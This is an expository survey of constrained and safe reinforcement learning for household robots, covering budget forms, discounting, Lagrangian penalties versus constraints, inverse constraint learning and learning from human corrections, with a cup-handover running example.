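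A designer can turn a state-wise constraint into a cumulative one by assigning each breach a cost of 1 and setting the budget to zero. The reverse is harder. *FISAR* (2020) argues that an allowance of a few breaches per episode cannot be divided among individual steps, since nobody knows in advance when the robot will need them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by using a threshold that changes during the episode. An episode stays within its budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. With a budget of 2, the threshold starts at 2, falls to 1 after one breach and reaches 0 after the second.

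The choice between these forms matters only when the user's budget for breaches is above zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the total of a 0-or-1 cost is zero exactly when no state in the episode breaks the rule. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if practically every episode has a total cost of zero. Limiting the expected cost to zero therefore requires perfect behaviour, at least in theory.

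### Requirements about order

"Don't let go of the cup until I have hold of it" depends on the order of events, and a cap on speed or total cost cannot express it. Temporal logic can. With the symbol U for "until", the rule becomes

(not released) U held

This formula also requires that the person eventually takes the cup, so a robot that never lets go of it breaks the rule. A weaker version of "until" removes this requirement.

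To use such a rule in training, an engineer translates it into an automaton, which tracks the stage an episode has reached. Here the stages are "not yet held" and "held", and releasing the cup in the first stage breaks the rule. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that adding the current stage to the robot's state lets the usual costs or safety filters enforce the rule. The robot must still be able to detect whether the person is holding the cup, which may be the hardest part.

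### What discounting does to a budget

The CMDP formula discounts costs in the same way as rewards, so at γ = 0.99 a breach at step 99 counts 0.37 times as much as one at step 0. But being hit by a robot arm late in an episode hurts a person as much as being hit early. In a handover, the robot's hand is often closest to the person in the late steps.

Lim and Yoo (2026) stress in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* that a budget has to use the same scale as the cost, and they add that many benchmark tasks set the budget as an undiscounted total. If someone discounts the costs of a 100-step handover by a factor of 0.99 per step but leaves the budget at 2, a policy can break the speed limit in each of the last five steps and stay within budget, because those breaches add up to only 1.89.

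*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for converting the budget. If the user allows breaches in a fraction q of N steps, then

d = q(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

A limit of two breaches in 100 steps gives q = 0.02 and d ≈ 1.27. The formula assumes that breaches are spread evenly over the episode. Two breaches at the very start have a discounted total of 1.99, which exceeds the budget, while three at the very end total 1.12 and stay within it. No single discounted budget can reproduce a limit of at most two breaches regardless of when they happen.

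Tetteh and Fleming's experiments contain a related mismatch. The implementations learned to predict discounted costs, but the tests added up undiscounted ones. A policy can therefore look acceptable during training but fail the test the user cares about.

### Why an expected budget cannot replace a chance constraint

Policies A and B have the same expected cost, so any limit d on that cost allows both or rules out both. The chance constraint allows only A, so no choice of d can make the two constraints agree.

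An expected budget can still guarantee a chance constraint if it is strict enough. Mestres and colleagues prove this by counting unsafe states. An episode with a breach contains at least one unsafe state, so

P(at least one unsafe state) ≤ E[number of unsafe states]

Keeping the expected number of breaches below 0.05 therefore ensures that at least 95% of episodes are free of them. But a policy can exceed this budget and still meet the 95% chance constraint. Policy A does so with an expected count of 2, which is 40 times the budget, because its breaches come 40 at a time. The more tightly breaches cluster, the more policies the budget rejects even though they meet the chance constraint.

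Discounting weakens the guarantee. For an episode of 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the permitted probability of a breach grows by a factor of about 1.71, so a nominal 5% becomes 8.6%. Dividing the budget by 1.71 restores the 5% but makes the constraint stricter. Mestres and colleagues still trained with discounted expected costs in their robot experiments. The chance constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because each episode shows only whether a breach occurred.

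For some limits, the two forms coincide. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a cost of 1 for entering a failure state, such as a humanoid robot falling over. If a fall ends the episode, the robot can incur the cost only once, and the undiscounted average cost is the probability of falling. An engineer could do the same for the cup by counting only the first breach, which gives policy A an average cost of 0.05 and policy B an average cost of 1. However, after the first breach, the constraint would no longer push the policy to slow down.

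### Which form suits which limit

The right form depends on how the harm adds up: within a step, over an episode or across many episodes.

| What the user wants | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Never go over 0.25 m/s near me" | State-wise constraint | One breach may be enough to cause harm |
| "Don't run out of battery before you're back" | Per-episode budget | The total for the run matters, not the use at any one step |
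| "Hardly ever spill the tea" | Chance constraint | A spill either happens in a run or doesn't |
| "If something goes wrong, it mustn't be serious" | CVaR | The size of the worst breaches matters |
| "Don't wear out the joints too quickly" | Expected cost | Wear adds up over many runs, so a bad run and a good one balance out |
| "Don't let go until I have hold of it" | Temporal logic | The order of events matters |

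The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for drones, treating collision avoidance as a constraint on each state and battery reserve as a constraint on the whole mission. A robot can have several of these constraints at once.

Users rarely name the form of constraint they want. Someone who says "stay below 0.25 m/s" has not said whether a tenth of a second at 0.26 m/s would bother them, or whether one day of serious breaches a month is worse than a slight breach at every handover. An engineer who writes the limit as an expected budget decides both questions for the user.

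### Why most research uses expected cost

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost, and an expected cumulative budget accounts for about half of the methods that Wachi and colleagues list. The main reason is mathematical convenience. Expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so an algorithm that can estimate and improve one can do the same for the other. If both use the same discount factor, an engineer can even combine them into one quantity:

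E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] − λE[Σₜ γᵗcₜ]

Once the multiplier λ is fixed, finding the right policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Kushwaha and colleagues show that when the problem is small and its transition probabilities are known, the entire CMDP can be written as a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state, and return and cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies.

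The alternatives lack some of this convenience. CVaR is not such a weighted sum. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) finds no straightforward way to optimise chance constraints directly when the robot can learn the transition probabilities only from experience, so it rewrites them as cumulative costs.

The surveys disagree about whether state-wise constraints are harder than cumulative ones. Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder because the policy must stay within the limit at every step, regardless of chance events. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier, both in theory and in practice. Both views can be right in different settings, since checking an action against a limit is simple when an engineer has a good model of what the action will do, but a robot that must discover the limit's consequences by trial and error has to break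 the limit first.

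## Whether a penalty in the reward can replace a constraint

Instead of imposing a separate constraint, an engineer could choose a suitable fixed λ and run ordinary reinforcement learning on r − λc, the reward minus a penalty for cost. This is common practice, and *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers frequently deploy penalty-trained controllers on real systems. The theoretical argument for this approach is also strong, except for its last step.

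### The argument for a single reward

The argument starts from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If so, some reward must capture the goal "hand over the cup quickly, but average no more than two breaches".

Optimisation theory offers a candidate. Write J_C(π) for the expected cost of a policy. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

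L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. Once λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises return minus λ times cost.

Suppose again that the cup-handing arm has a budget of 2 and can only use the fast policy (return 0.669, cost 20), the slow policy (return 0.547, cost 0) or a random mixture of them. For any λ, the highest value of L is at least the best return within the budget, because the subtracted term is never positive for a policy within the budget. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that return.

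In the cup example, L is 0.669 − 18λ for the fast policy and 0.547 + 2λ for the slow one. The larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, at λ* ≈ 0.0061, where both are about 0.559. The best permitted mixture, with one fast handover in ten, has the same return, so the duality gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for CMDPs in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget. The proof uses the fact that any two policies can be mixed into a third whose return and cost both lie the same fraction of the way between theirs. The best achievable return, plotted against the budget, therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. This means a straight line can touch the curve from above at the user's budget, and the slope of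 that line is λ*. Neural networks can't represent every policy, but the resulting loss is small if the network is flexible enough.

The result assumes that the transition probabilities are known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability could lie anywhere in a range and the policy must allow for the worst case. The gap in this example is above zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. This limits how far the result applies to a robot trained in an imperfect simulator.

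If the duality gap is zero, a best multiplier λ* exists, and according to the argument, training on r − λ*c will solve the constrained problem.

### Why the best multiplier does not identify the best policy

At λ = 0.0061, the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of them have the same return minus penalty, about 0.547. Training could produce any of them, including the policy that is always fast and has ten times the permitted cost. At a slightly lower λ the fast policy alone scores highest, and at a slightly higher λ the slow policy does. No value of λ makes the mixture that the budget allows the only best policy.

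When the duality gap is zero, λ* gives the right value for the best return but may not lead to the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too, and some of those break the limit. Such ties are probably common. Maximising the Lagrangian at λ* is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so it always has an optimal policy that never randomises. If the constrained problem has only randomising solutions, that policy ties with them without solving the constrained problem.

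Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the mistake the "scalarization fallacy" and illustrates it with two states, left and right. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. There it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but a safety score of −1. If it starts on the right, it can only stay there, which earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step matters. The average safety score must be at least 0.

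If p is the probability of staying on the left, then

- average reward = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p)
- average safety score = 0.2 − 0.8(1 − p)

The safety score reaches its threshold of 0 at p = 0.75, where the average reward is 0.4. Any smaller p breaks the constraint, and any larger p earns less. Now suppose an engineer replaces the constraint by adding λ times the safety score to the reward, which is equivalent to subtracting a cost. The sum is

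0.2(1 + λ) + 0.8(1 − p)(1 − λ)

| Weight | Policies that maximise the sum | Average reward | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ < 1 | Always move right (p = 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| λ = 1 | All of them | 0.2 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| λ > 1 | Always stay left (p = 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent breaks the constraint if the penalty weight is below 1 and earns only half the reward it could have if the weight is above 1. At exactly 1, the sum is 0.4 for every p, so training does not favor p = 0.75 over any other value.

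Szepesvári compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random. Every strategy, including always playing rock, then has the same expected winnings. But a player who always plays rock will lose once the opponent adapts, so only random play is safe. Similarly, the correct policy is the one that still does well when the multiplier λ can change in response. Many constrained algorithms therefore adjust λ during training.

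The second counterexample, from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, resembles a patrol robot's job. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two actions in each location with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time at the base and a third in each region.

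With a reward of 1 for time at the base and weights λ₁ and λ₂ for time in the two regions, no choice of weights reliably produces that policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays in the region with the higher weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

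### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep changing the multiplier while the robot operates. During training, the policy receives λ as an extra input and learns what to do for many values of it. During operation, λ starts at zero and changes after each batch of steps. For a cost with a budget d, their rule becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the cost just incurred and η is a step size. The multiplier serves as a memory of how far the robot has overspent.

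In the cup example with η = 0.001, the first handover is fast and costs 20, which raises λ to 0.018. Each slow handover then lowers λ by 0.002. After a few handovers, the arm settles into a cycle of one fast handover followed by nine slow ones, with an average cost of exactly 2. This sequence solves the constrained problem, although neither the fast policy nor the slow one does so alone.

They prove that, under standard assumptions, this method meets the constraints in the long run with probability 1 and earns a return close to the best possible. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. The guarantee applies to long-run averages. Sootla and colleagues also add a memory of past costs to the state, but their method limits the cost of every episode.

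### Does the user want a robot that randomises?

These counterexamples may be irrelevant to a real user, since nobody who asks for a speed limit wants the arm to ignore it in one handover out of ten, whether at random or on a schedule. Szepesvári concedes that randomisation is often "too hard to sell" because it makes a system difficult to explain and hold to account. A finite problem with one constraint has a solution that randomises in at most one state, but that would hardly reassure the person in the chair. Ruling out randomisation altogether is also difficult, because even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem.

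Ruling it out doesn't rescue the penalty either. Suppose the user will accept two brief breaches in every handover. The arm can then cover two steps of the last metre at 0.5 m/s and the rest at 0.25 m/s, which gives a handover at step 58, a return of 0.558 and a cost of 2. This policy involves no chance, and its return is almost as high as that of the mixture. Yet no fixed charge per breach makes it the best policy. With k fast steps, the return minus penalty is

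0.99⁶⁰⁻ᵏ − λk

Each additional fast step raises the return by slightly more than the one before, while the penalty per step stays the same. The penalized return is therefore always highest with either no fast steps or all 20. At λ = 0.0061, the two-step policy scores lower than both.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple example of the same failure. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, and the answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 when the weight c is below 1, which breaks the constraint, and x = 0 when c is above 1, which is stricter than necessary. At c = 1, both of those points minimise the penalised objective, and π/6 still gives a higher value.

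### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, even when a suitable weight exists. Part of their argument is practical. A user can set a budget to the result they want, but a weight sets only a rate of exchange, and nobody knows in advance which result it will produce. In one of their experiments, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be set to zero, finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs.

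In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude brought the average within one percentage point of that target. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier reached the target with 15 of the same 20 values as its step size. The classifier's accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this experiment and under 2% in the other.

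These experiments did not involve robots, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid of weights might have included one that worked. But the cup example also shows that a small change in weight can produce a large jump in behaviour, since lowering λ from 0.007 to 0.006 raises the cost from 0 to 20.

That jump also illustrates their concern about accountability. Anyone can see that a developer who changes a budget from 2 to 20 has relaxed the limit. Changing a weight from 0.007 to 0.006 has the same effect but looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated limit to check the result against.

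They do accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. If a user just wants the arm to move a little more gently, a penalty may express that preference better than a constraint. They also grant that penalties are simple to use and often give adequate results.

### When a penalty does work

The best case for a penalty is a limit that the robot must never break. With a budget of zero in the cup example, the slow policy is the right answer, and any λ above 0.0061 selects it. The exact value no longer matters. (The theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not cover this case, because no policy can be strictly below a budget of zero.)

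Massiani and colleagues prove a general version for robots whose actions have predictable results. They consider a set of failure states that the robot must never enter. Other states are also unsafe because failure has become unavoidable. For example, an arm just outside the 1 m zone may be moving too fast to brake in time. From any state where failure is still avoidable, every failure penalty above some finite size makes the optimal policy safe and as good at the task as any safe policy can be.

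This covers many of the limits that users care about most, but it applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. An arm that receives a huge penalty for every clumsy movement near the person may learn to stay away and never deliver the cup. The best choice is therefore probably the smallest penalty that still enforces the limit, but that value is often impossible to calculate. Their proof also assumes that nothing happens by chance. If the person might lean forward unexpectedly, every useful policy may carry some risk, and the size of the penalty again determines how much risk the robot takes.

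Penalties can also work for budgets above zero if they apply only to the excess. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem of this kind. Under suitable conditions, maximising

J(π) − κ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

has exactly the same solutions as the constrained problem for every κ above λ*. In Szepesvári's example, with κ = 2 and the penalty on any shortfall in the average safety score, staying left with probability 0.75 gives 0.4. Always staying gives 0.2, and always moving gives 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. The correct policy is now the only winner. However, this penalty depends on the policy's average over many episodes, so an engineer cannot write it as a reward for a single step. It also contains the budget d, which makes it a way of solving the constrained problem rather than a way of avoiding it. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

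If the budget applies to each episode, a step-by-step reward can enforce it as long as the state includes the cost so far. For the user who accepts two breaches per handover, the reward could include no penalty for the first two and a large penalty for each one after that. The best policy then uses exactly two fast steps. In a related result for chance constraints, Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty guarantees that the solution meets the constraint if the state tracks the cost in this way. The penalty their guarantee requires doubles each time the permitted probability of exceeding the budget halves.

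Experimental evidence on ordinary penalties is mixed. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints on a set of simulated robot tasks and outperformed the constrained algorithm CPO. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that penalty methods still need careful tuning, and that without it they produce policies that are too cautious or keep breaking the limit. They add that methods with an adjustable multiplier have a similar weakness, because the multiplier reacts late, so the policy swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour.

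### Which goals a single reward can express

The failure of the last step also casts doubt on the first premise, the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies five conditions on a person's preferences. A single reward that depends only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds.

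A budget on expected cost can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small abstract example, and the cup policies behave the same way. Let A be the permitted mixture with a cost of 2, B the fast policy, and C the slow one. With a budget of 2, A is preferred to B because B is far over the limit. Now suppose two lotteries each use C nine times out of ten, and the tenth time one uses A and the other uses B. Both lotteries are within the budget, and the one with B has the higher return, so the preference reverses.

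This result can count against either the single reward or the average budget. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. Bowling and colleagues treat independence as a requirement of rationality, so the constrained objective falls outside what they mean by a goal. Their view has some force for household robots, because the reversal arises from letting safe handovers offset dangerous ones, and few users would ask for that.

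Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result by a different argument. They show that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal involving several rewards only when that goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. Maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold doesn't qualify, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets or none can exceed. In the cup example, a policy with a cost of 2.1 should rank below every policy within the budget, however high its return, but a weighted sum would let a high enough return make up for the excess cost.

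Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. For any single policy that does not randomise and looks only at the current state, some reward makes it optimal, such as one that is higher when the robot does what that policy would do. But an engineer would have to know the policy before writing the reward. Skalse and Abate also argue that in robotics the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly because training rarely finds the best one. The same restriction applies to the reward models that algorithms fit to people's comparisons, since most of these also produce a single number for each step.

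## Inferring limits from demonstrations, corrections and takeovers

Someone has to write a constraint down before it can keep a robot within a limit. A user who cannot express a limit in numbers may still reveal it by doing the task themselves or by stopping the robot when it goes wrong. Several methods try to infer the limit from this behaviour.

### Limits that show in what an expert avoids

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, on the assumption that the demonstrator was trying to maximise it. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the designer supplies the reward and the algorithm infers constraints instead. If a path with a higher reward was available and the expert never took it, the algorithm infers that the path is forbidden.

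Suppose a carer shows a robot arm how to bring a cup to a seated person. The robot's hand can go across the person's plate, around the plate, or behind the chair. The designer's reward favours short routes, so these routes have returns of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. In five demonstrations, the carer always goes around the plate. This would be surprising if only the reward mattered, because the route across the plate has a higher return, but a rule against reaching across the plate would explain it.

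Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a limit that is hard to write down. The safe gap between cars merging on a highway depends on speed, traffic and weather, and experienced drivers judge it without a formula.

### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They start from a nominal model, which contains the states, actions and reward but not the limits. A constraint C is a set of state-action pairs that must not occur. It can rule out a state, an action or a feature, such as being above the plate. They assume that the expert usually, but not always, picks trajectories with high returns:

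P(ξ | C) = exp R(ξ) / Z(C) if trajectory ξ respects C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp R over all the trajectories that C still permits. The formula extends the Bradley-Terry model from a choice between two trajectories to a choice among all of them. (It applies when actions have predictable results.)

The likelihood of several demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. Since C affects the result only through Z(C), the best constraint makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything the expert did. The algorithm therefore works as follows:

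1. Calculate how probable each trajectory is in the nominal model.
2. For every candidate constraint that no demonstration breaks, add up the probability of the trajectories it would rule out.
3. Adopt the candidate that rules out the most probability, then repeat with the trajectories that remain.

For the carer's five demonstrations, the numbers are:

| Forbidden routes | Probability of going around the plate | Likelihood of all five demonstrations |
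|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Behind the chair | 0.27 | 0.0014 |
| Across the plate | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the route across the plate makes the demonstrations about 240 times more likely, so the algorithm adopts that constraint first. Forbidding the route behind the chair as well raises the likelihood further, even though the carer may have avoided that route because it was too long. Adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks can never lower the likelihood, so an algorithm without a stopping rule would forbid everything the expert did not do. For this reason, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual goal as the minimum set of constraints that best explains the data.

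The method also needs a reward, which can be generic, such as reaching the goal quickly, or learned from behaviour recorded before the limit existed. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space so that they could detect a new obstacle from later recordings.

The algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the carer reaches across the plate even once, the algorithm cannot learn a rule against doing so and may learn a weaker one instead.

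### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Checking candidate constraints one by one works on a small grid but not for an arm with continuous joint angles. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidates with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output runs from 0 for forbidden to 1 for permitted. Their method also doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Training alternates between the policy and the network:

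1. Train a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost close to zero, where the cost comes from 1 − ζ. An adjustable multiplier enforces this.
2. Run the policy and collect its trajectories.
3. Change the network's parameters in the direction (average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's trajectories).
4. Return to step 1 until the policy behaves like the expert.

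In the cup example, the first policy mostly reaches across the plate. The carer never does, so step 3 lowers ζ there, and the next policy avoids the plate. Once the policy's trajectories match the carer's, the two averages cancel. An extra term in the training objective pushes ζ towards 1 to discourage unnecessary prohibitions. Retraining the policy after every small change would be slow, so the algorithm reuses old trajectories with adjusted weights for several updates. It stops reusing them when the current constraint would produce a very different policy.

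Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden limit barred them from going more than 3 units behind the origin. The method and a variant of the imitation method GAIL matched the expert's performance on both robots, while a simple classifier trained to tell expert trajectories from others did much worse.

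ICRL differed from GAIL when the researchers transferred the constraints learned on Ant to two other robots: Point, a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle, and an Ant with two of its legs disabled. Only the constraint learned by ICRL let the new robots reach expert-level performance. With the constraints from the two comparison methods, the robots never broke the limit but earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint, apparently because those constraints forbade so much that the robots could not do their tasks.

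In 2021 this was early evidence that a limit learned from one robot could apply to another, but the test conditions were favourable. For the transfer to Point, the researchers gave the network only the robot's position, which was exactly what the hidden limit depended on. To learn "no faster than 0.25 m/s near me" in the same way, someone would have to know in advance that speed and distance were the relevant inputs.

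### A limit, a low reward or chance

The carer's behaviour could also be due to chance. If only the route across the plate is forbidden, the carer should still go behind the chair 27% of the time. The probability that five demonstrations would all miss the route behind the chair is 0.21, so not seeing it is weak evidence that it is forbidden. With fifteen demonstrations, the probability falls below 0.01. But an expert could avoid a route with a very low return in hundreds of demonstrations, even if no rule forbids it. Demonstrations are therefore informative about a limit only where the reward would have given the expert a reason to break it.

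A low reward is harder to rule out. Suppose the designer gave the route across the plate a value of 3, but the carer values it at 0 because the cup might drip on the food. The carer would still use it in a hurry. The five demonstrations then have a likelihood of 0.13, compared with 0.21 if the route is forbidden, so they hardly favour either explanation. If the carer's true value were −10, even thousands of demonstrations might not distinguish the two explanations.

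The distinction matters when circumstances change. If a wheelchair blocks the way around the plate, a robot that has learned a low reward for reaching across the plate may still do it, while one that has learned a constraint will not, even if the user would have preferred that it reach across rather than take the long way round.

Liu and colleagues note that ICRL methods usually assume the reward is known, because many pairs of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations. This makes the problem easier to solve, but any mistake in the reward can then lead the method to infer the wrong limit. The assumption that experts act near-optimally carries the same risk.

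### When a recovered reward carries over to new conditions

In the reverse problem, the limits are known but the reward is not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a reward recovered from an expert still leads to the right behaviour after the robot's dynamics or the budgets change.

They give an example with two actions, which could stand for a slow and a fast handover. The rewards are 0 and 2, and the expert may choose the fast one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, an expert who chooses by the exponential rule would pick the fast one 88% of the time, so the limit holds the rate to exactly 75%. An observer who ignores the limit would infer a reward difference of log 3 ≈ 1.1. But one who knows about it can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1, because any larger value leads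 to the same behaviour.

This uncertainty is harmless while the limit stays in place. If the user removes the limit, a robot with a reward difference of 1.1 will choose the fast handover 75% of the time, whereas the expert would choose it 88% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward recovered from demonstrations is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour for all nearby dynamics and all budgets if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant. The proof assumes technical conditions, including a regularisation term, such as entropy, that gives each problem a single best policy. Demonstrations usually do not determine the reward this precisely because, even without limits, different rewards can have the same best policy. For example, an engineer can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back when the robot leaves without changing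 the best policy. When a limit constrains the expert's behaviour, the reward is even more uncertain.

One remedy is to restrict the possible rewards in advance so that they cannot reproduce the safety cost or these cancelling bonuses. But checking this condition requires knowing the dynamics and the constraints. The theorem takes the constraints as given, so it doesn't cover a constraint that the robot has learned.

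### Whether a separate constraint model helps

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can in principle work without a constraint model if the conditions stay the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when each problem has a single best policy, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with reward r − λ*c. Having a single best policy rules out the ties that make λ* unreliable in a standard CMDP. A flexible enough reward model can therefore include the limit as a penalty and reproduce the expert's behaviour.

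A learned reward that has absorbed a limit can lead to worse policies when conditions change. In a simulated grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered rewards with and without accounting for the limits, then removed the limits. Policies trained on the rewards recovered without accounting for the limits fell short of the best possible score by 0.29 or 0.59, depending on the type of reward model. The shortfall was at most 0.002 when the method had accounted for the limits.

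That experiment assumed the right limits were known. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) infer both the reward and the constraint. Their algorithm first uses inverse reinforcement learning to find an overall reward. It then attributes as much of that reward as possible to task features that the engineer chose, such as the distance to the goal, and treats the remainder as the constraint.

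They tested the method on a simulated tray that had to carry an object without letting it tilt more than 15°. After learning from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the system had to carry other objects between new positions. Its success rate reached 89.1%, and its largest lead over the next best method, the ICRL of Anwar and colleagues, was 72%. The success rates of ICRL and two similar methods fell sharply with new objects, probably because their constraints still contained parts of the original task.

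A real Franka Panda arm also learned from 16 demonstrations with the bar and then carried a T-shaped object. The demonstrations came from a policy trained with a hand-written constraint, so the experiments test whether the method can recover a known limit, not whether it can discover a person's limit.

On this evidence, a separate constraint model is mainly useful when the robot will face new objects, tasks, bodies or budgets. It may add little for a robot that repeats one task under unchanged limits.

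### Pushes and takeovers

A person giving a demonstration has to do the whole task, but a person correcting a robot only has to react to it, for example by pushing the arm away or taking over the controls. Corrections can also be more informative about a limit, because they happen when the robot has done something the person will not accept, whereas demonstrations normally contain only acceptable behaviour.

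To learn from a push, an algorithm can compare the path the robot had planned with the path after the push. If the reward is a weighted sum of features Φ, a simple update of the weights w is

w ← w + η[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

where η is a step size. If a push increases the hand's average distance from the person from 0.3 m to 0.5 m, the weight on distance rises by 0.2η and the next plan stays further away. If the same push tilts the cup, however, the robot also learns that the person likes a tilted cup.

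*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) cites earlier work in which Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot learn from physical corrections one feature at a time. Bobu and colleagues estimate whether the robot's current model can explain a correction. If the model's features do not include a glass on the table, for instance, it cannot explain a push meant to protect the glass.

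In a takeover, the person steers the robot until it is safe to hand back control. HG-DAgger, a standard method, adds the person's actions to the training data and trains the policy to imitate them. The policy then learns what to do only in the situations where the person was in control, and often needs another takeover a moment later for a similar mistake.

### Spreading one takeover over the next steps

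Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use each takeover to train the robot on several steps. Before the robot acts, a predictor forecasts where it would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its proposed action. The person sees this forecast on a screen and, if it shows the robot heading for trouble, can take over before the mistake happens.

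The algorithm records the robot's proposed action aₙ and the person's action aₕ. It then assumes that the person would also prefer aₕ to aₙ in each of the first L forecast states. For every such state s̃, the training loss is

−log σ(β[log π(aₕ|s̃) − log π(aₙ|s̃)])

This is the DPO formula for single actions, without the frozen reference policy. A second loss trains the policy to imitate what the person did. If the forecast shows the arm speeding towards the person as it hands them a cup, and the person brakes it, the robot learns to brake in its current state and in the next few states it would have reached.

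The robot learns little about the dangerous states ahead when the horizon L is short, but with a long horizon it learns the wrong response, because braking may be correct now but not half a second later. In a simulated driving task, success peaked at L = 4 (0.4 seconds) and declined with longer horizons.

With a human expert supervising that task, the learned policy succeeded in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the best earlier method and 95% for the expert. The expert controlled 2,900 of the training steps, compared with 4,900 under the earlier method. Training took 12 minutes.

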